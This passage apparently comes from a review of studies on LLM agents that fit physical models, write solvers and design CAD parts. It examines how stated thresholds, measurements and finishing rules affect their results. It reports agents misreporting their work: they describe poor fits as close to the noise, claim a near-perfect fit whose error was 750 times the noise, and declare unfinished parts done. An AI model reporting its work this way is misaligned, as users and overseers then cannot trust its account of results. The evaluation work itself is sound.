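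Frochte and Schmidt scored each fit by its root-mean-square error divided by the noise. Like reduced chi-squared, this ratio is close to 1 for a good fit. They set the acceptance threshold at √2 (about 1.41). At that ratio, the model's own error is as large as the noise, because the squares of independent errors add. The agents knew the noise level but not the threshold.

Nine of the language models met the threshold at least once. On four simulated devices, 80 of their 138 runs succeeded and 58 failed. In 39 of the failed runs, the agent delivered a fit whose error exceeded the threshold even on the data used for fitting, typically at 3.6 times the noise. Only six fits met the threshold on those data but failed on the validation experiment. Eleven deliveries broke the construction rules or didn't run, and two files contained the starting values instead of the fitted ones. For one of those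 two files, the agent reported a nearly perfect fit, although the file's error was 750 times the noise.

All 39 poor fits came from language models that had met the threshold on another task. Whether they count as poor doesn't depend much on the exact threshold, since 25 of them exceeded even three times the noise.

The agents nearly always had the evidence, since the errors in their own reports were above the threshold in 37 of the 39 runs. In 23 runs, the agent mentioned an error above the noise or a limitation of the model but delivered the report anyway, much like the agents that reported a count after a warning. In another 10, the agent described the fit as close to the noise when its own numbers showed otherwise.

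Many of the poor fits had the same cause. On the first two devices, 17 of the 22 agents with poor fits had connected the recorded samples of the input force with straight lines, and none of the 38 successful ones had. The real force switched abruptly, so the straight lines turned each switch into a ramp, and no choice of mass or stiffness could correct the error. Agents examined the residuals for patterns more often in runs with poor fits (19 of 22) than in successful ones (16 of 38), perhaps because a poor fit gave them more to explain. The residuals showed that something was wrong, but not that the fault was in the input.

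### Stating how close is close enough

Frochte and Schmidt then tested whether agents would do better if they knew the threshold. They chose three combinations of language model and device that had often produced poor fits, and changed only the task text. One version stated the threshold. Another also told the agent to compare every error with it, repair the fitted model if necessary, and say so if the model it delivered was still above the threshold. The table shows the number of successful runs.

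| | Original text | Threshold stated | Threshold and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, weight on a spring | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, sled with friction | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 (28 billion parameters), sled with friction | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 0 of 9 | 5 of 11 | 8 of 13 |

This is good evidence that the stated threshold caused the improvement, because the control runs took place at the same time under otherwise identical conditions. But Frochte and Schmidt chose the combinations because agents had failed at them, so the gain would probably be smaller on other tasks. There are also too few runs to tell whether the extra instruction helped.

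Stating the threshold in the task improved agents' reports more reliably than their fits. Agents given the threshold compared their errors with it in 23 of 24 runs and never described a fit above it as close to the noise. In four of the nine control reports, agents did describe such a fit that way. The fits improved only when the agent also stopped interpolating linearly between the input samples. Six of Sonnet 5's runs on the sled stayed above the threshold on their fitting data, and Sonnet 5 acknowledged this in all six reports.

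The experiment varied the standard for judging a residual but didn't vary whether the agent could see one. It suggests that tool output should include the standard for an acceptable value, but a single rule won't suit every task. Frochte and Schmidt also used recordings of a real switching magnet, where slight timing errors at sharp switches dominate the residual. A residual threshold would have passed only 1 of 35 runs, while a list of practical features, such as how fast the magnet closes, passed 14.

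### Measuring before claiming to be finished

A harness can also prevent an agent from finishing until the agent has seen the evidence. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) tested this in *Done Is Not Correct* on computer-aided design (CAD) tasks, where agents wrote code for mechanical parts such as washers and flanges. They counted a silent failure when the code produced a valid solid and the agent declared the part finished, but the part missed at least one requirement.

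Four language models each attempted 13 tasks three times in each condition, for 156 attempts per condition. In the first condition, the agent wrote its code once and never saw the resulting part. In the second, the harness ran the code and returned measurements, such as the volume and the radius and depth of each hole. It didn't return the requirements or indicate whether the part met them. If the agent declared the part finished while submitting new code, the harness rejected the claim and prompted the agent to review the measurements first.

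Silent failures fell from 22 attempts (14.1%) to 5 (3.2%), and the share of correct parts rose from 64.1% to 77.6%. But agents in the second condition also had up to four turns to revise their code, so the improvement could come from the measurements, the extra turns or the rule about finishing.

In an ablation, agents kept the measurements and the extra turns but no longer had to review their latest code before finishing. Silent failures rose to 14, and the share of correct parts fell to 64.1%, the same as with a single attempt. Of the parts that agents declared finished, 67.6% were correct without the review requirement and 96.0% with it. Rodrigues and colleagues attribute the improvement to the requirement, not to the feedback.

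The two are hard to separate, however. An agent that submits new code and finishes in the same message never sees the measurements of its final part, so the rule also determines whether the agent sees the diagnostic. This makes the ablation one of the closest experiments to a direct comparison of agents with and without diagnostics. But under the rule, the agent also gets another turn and learns that its claim was not accepted. A version with the same rejection but no measurements would show how much of the gain comes from the request to look again.

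The difference between 14 and 5 silent failures could be due to chance (p = 0.056), though the differences in correct parts and correct claims are less likely to be. For two of the four language models, the runs without the rule took place three months after the runs with it, so changes in the models or services may have contributed. The L-bracket task had an ambiguous description, but silent failures in the main comparison still fell from 16 to 2 of 144 attempts when that task was excluded.

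The measurements didn't always change the agent's decision. DeepSeek V3.2 designed a bushing with a hole 15 mm deep instead of the required 30 mm. The agent noted from the measurement that the hole was half the required depth but still declared the part finished, with a stated confidence of 60%.

In a third condition, a separate checker that used the same language model received the measurements and told the coder what to change. This condition had only four silent failures, but 61.5% of the parts were correct. In 53 of the 60 failed attempts, the coder never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the coder crashed more often because it received the checker's comments instead of the raw measurements. The checker also held back 11 correct parts.

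These measurements are easier to use than most solver diagnostics, because an agent can compare a hole's depth directly with the specification.

### Errors that stop the solver

In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) used Claude agents to simulate an electrode that converts carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. The agents wrote the solver from a guide containing the equations, parameters and checks. They built it in five stages, growing it from 400 unknowns to 1,480, and a person normally reviewed the results between stages. The finished simulations differed from one built in COMSOL, a commercial simulation package, by about 0.7% of the peak carbon monoxide current.

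Earlier versions of the guide left out a sign convention. As a result, in five of six early builds, the agent had carbon dioxide leaving the system where it should have entered, and the solver failed to converge. Each failure prompted an investigation. Some agents found the wrong sign themselves, while others needed a person to suggest checking it.

A solver can also report convergence for points that have only partly converged. This happened in two later builds because the convergence criteria were too loose. The agents didn't notice the odd points, but after people spotted them on a plot and pointed them out, the agents traced them to the criteria and tightened the tolerance.

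Castro and colleagues also planted one error in each of four copies of the guide and gave each copy to Claude Opus 4.8. A fifth build used the correct guide as a control.

| Planted error | Visible symptom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign in a boundary condition | The solver failed | Found unaided |
| Missing term in a conservation law | The Jacobian became singular | Found after a hint |
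| Wrong units in a formula | Values came out 30 times too large | Found unaided |
| Missing correction for porous material | Almost none; the residuals converged | Never found |

The Jacobian matrix describes how each equation's residual responds to a small change in each unknown. If it is singular, its condition number is infinite, and some change in the unknowns has no effect on the residuals to first order. The agents could inspect the Jacobian and report its condition number, which Castro and colleagues consider an advantage over commercial software. However, the agent still needed a hint to find the missing term, even though a singular matrix is the clearest sign of a problem that a condition number can provide.

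Castro and colleagues suggest that the agent found errors unaided when they contradicted something else in the guide. The reversed sign conflicted with an equation elsewhere, and the wrong units conflicted with a constant in the formula. This explanation is tentative because there was only one build per error. All the agents could inspect their solvers freely, so the study can't show how many errors they would have found without convergence information.

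### Errors that leave the residual small

The error the agent never found was in how fast dissolved substances spread through the electrode. They spread more slowly in a porous material, but the altered guide omitted the correction for this everywhere. The residuals converged at every stage, and the total charge balanced almost exactly. When the agent fitted the reaction parameters to experimental data, the fit compensated for most of the error. The finished simulation matched the experiment, but one of its parameters, the exchange current density, was 41% lower than in every other build. A voltage at the edge of its expected range hinted at the problem, but the agent found another explanation and dismissed it.

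One of Frochte and Schmidt's physical models had an even more basic flaw. The 28-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 had built this model of a battery-powered electric motor. The motor model's error was at most 1.03 times the noise in every experiment the agent had received, and the model passed five experiments the agent had never seen. Yet over 20 seconds, the simulated motor drew 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy.

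This could happen because the agent separately fitted two constants, k₁ and k₂, that are the same quantity for this type of motor. The battery voltage equals the resistance times the current, plus k₁ times the motor's speed, plus a term for the inductance. The torque equals k₂ times the current. The motor therefore converts electrical power of k₁ × speed × current into mechanical power of k₂ × speed × current, and the two are equal only when k₁ equals k₂. The agent got 0.614 for k₁ and 1.158 for k₂, so the simulated motor delivered about 1.89 times the power it converted.

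No number of current and speed recordings could have revealed the mistake. Halving the voltage, resistance, inductance and k₁ together halves every term of the first equation, which leaves its solution unchanged. The torque doesn't change either, so the simulated current and speed stay the same. Frochte and Schmidt found the error by comparing electrical with mechanical power. Of the 68 physical models with a motor or similar converter, only this one failed the check, so the case shows that such errors can happen but not that they are common.

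A condition number for the fit could have given a partial warning by showing that some combination of parameters had no effect on the measurements, but it wouldn't have shown that the model created energy. Correct models of this device could trigger the same warning, because some parameters, such as the two resistances, affect the measurements only through their sum. To catch errors like these, an agent needs an independent check, such as a conservation law or a comparison with separately built software.

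### Separating diagnosis from extra attempts

Systems that give an agent a diagnosis usually also give it more chances to revise its work. In *Re4* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2025), one language model wrote numerical solvers and another reviewed the code together with its output, warnings and error messages. The first model then revised the code in two rounds. On six types of differential equation, the share of programs that ran and returned usable numbers rose from 59% to 82% for DeepSeek-R1, from 66% to 87% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 60% to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

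Some revisions fixed numerical mistakes. DeepSeek-R1's first solver for flow in a channel calculated slopes at one edge of the grid using values from the opposite edge. After review, the solver used only neighbouring points. But more review didn't always improve accuracy. On a shock-wave problem, the average error rose slightly in the second round for all three language models.

The hardest task was simulating the flow past a cylinder. Cheng and colleagues report success at each stage for GPT-5-mini.

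| Stage | Programs that ran |
|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 0% |
| With a plan from a third language model | 9.1% |
| After one review and revision | 45.5% |
| After two reviews and revisions | 54.5% |

Each review gave the programmer both a diagnosis and another attempt. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a programmer that revised its code without the review, or one that read only the raw output, so it's unclear whether the diagnosis or the extra attempts caused the rise from 9.1% to 54.5%.

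*Re4* also included linear systems with very large condition numbers. After two rounds, 43–57% of the solution methods the language models wrote had an error below 0.01. At first, none of GPT-4.1-mini's did. But Cheng and colleagues had chosen systems with known solutions, so the reviewer saw the true error. The result therefore doesn't show that agents can judge an answer by its residual and condition number.

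Chen and Yin's auto-diagnosis system tests its diagnoses before acting on them. In one example, GPT-5.5 examined its own solver for power-flow equations by calculating the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, which approaches zero as the matrix becomes singular. In a sample of 200 cases, those with a value of at most 0.16 needed 5.78 steps on average, compared with 5.01 for the rest. The pattern held in 4,000 further cases.

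Each step required a computationally intensive matrix factorization, so the agent searched the literature for methods that make more progress per factorization and found two. The first reduced the average running time from 0.73 to 0.49 seconds with almost the same residual. The second reduced the residual more than a thousandfold and the running time slightly. This test compared the methods with the original solver, so it shows that they worked, but not that the agent needed the diagnosis to find them.

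The main ablation can't show that either, because it removed the diagnoses along with the methods. Chen and Yin also tested whether more attempts would be enough, by letting the language models revise a power-flow solver five times without the diagnoses or the methods. The error grew in GPT-5.5's solver and barely changed in Claude Sonnet 5's. The full system reduced the error for both, so its advantage doesn't come from extra attempts alone.

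Chen and Yin argue that the models mainly lacked a diagnosis, not numerical knowledge. During training, the language model had probably encountered the rescaling method that fixed the generator-scheduling solver, but its original solver didn't use it. Their explanation is plausible, but the system also had the agent read the paper describing the method, check the method's assumptions and test an implementation. Giving some agents only the diagnosis and others only the tested method would show which they had been missing.
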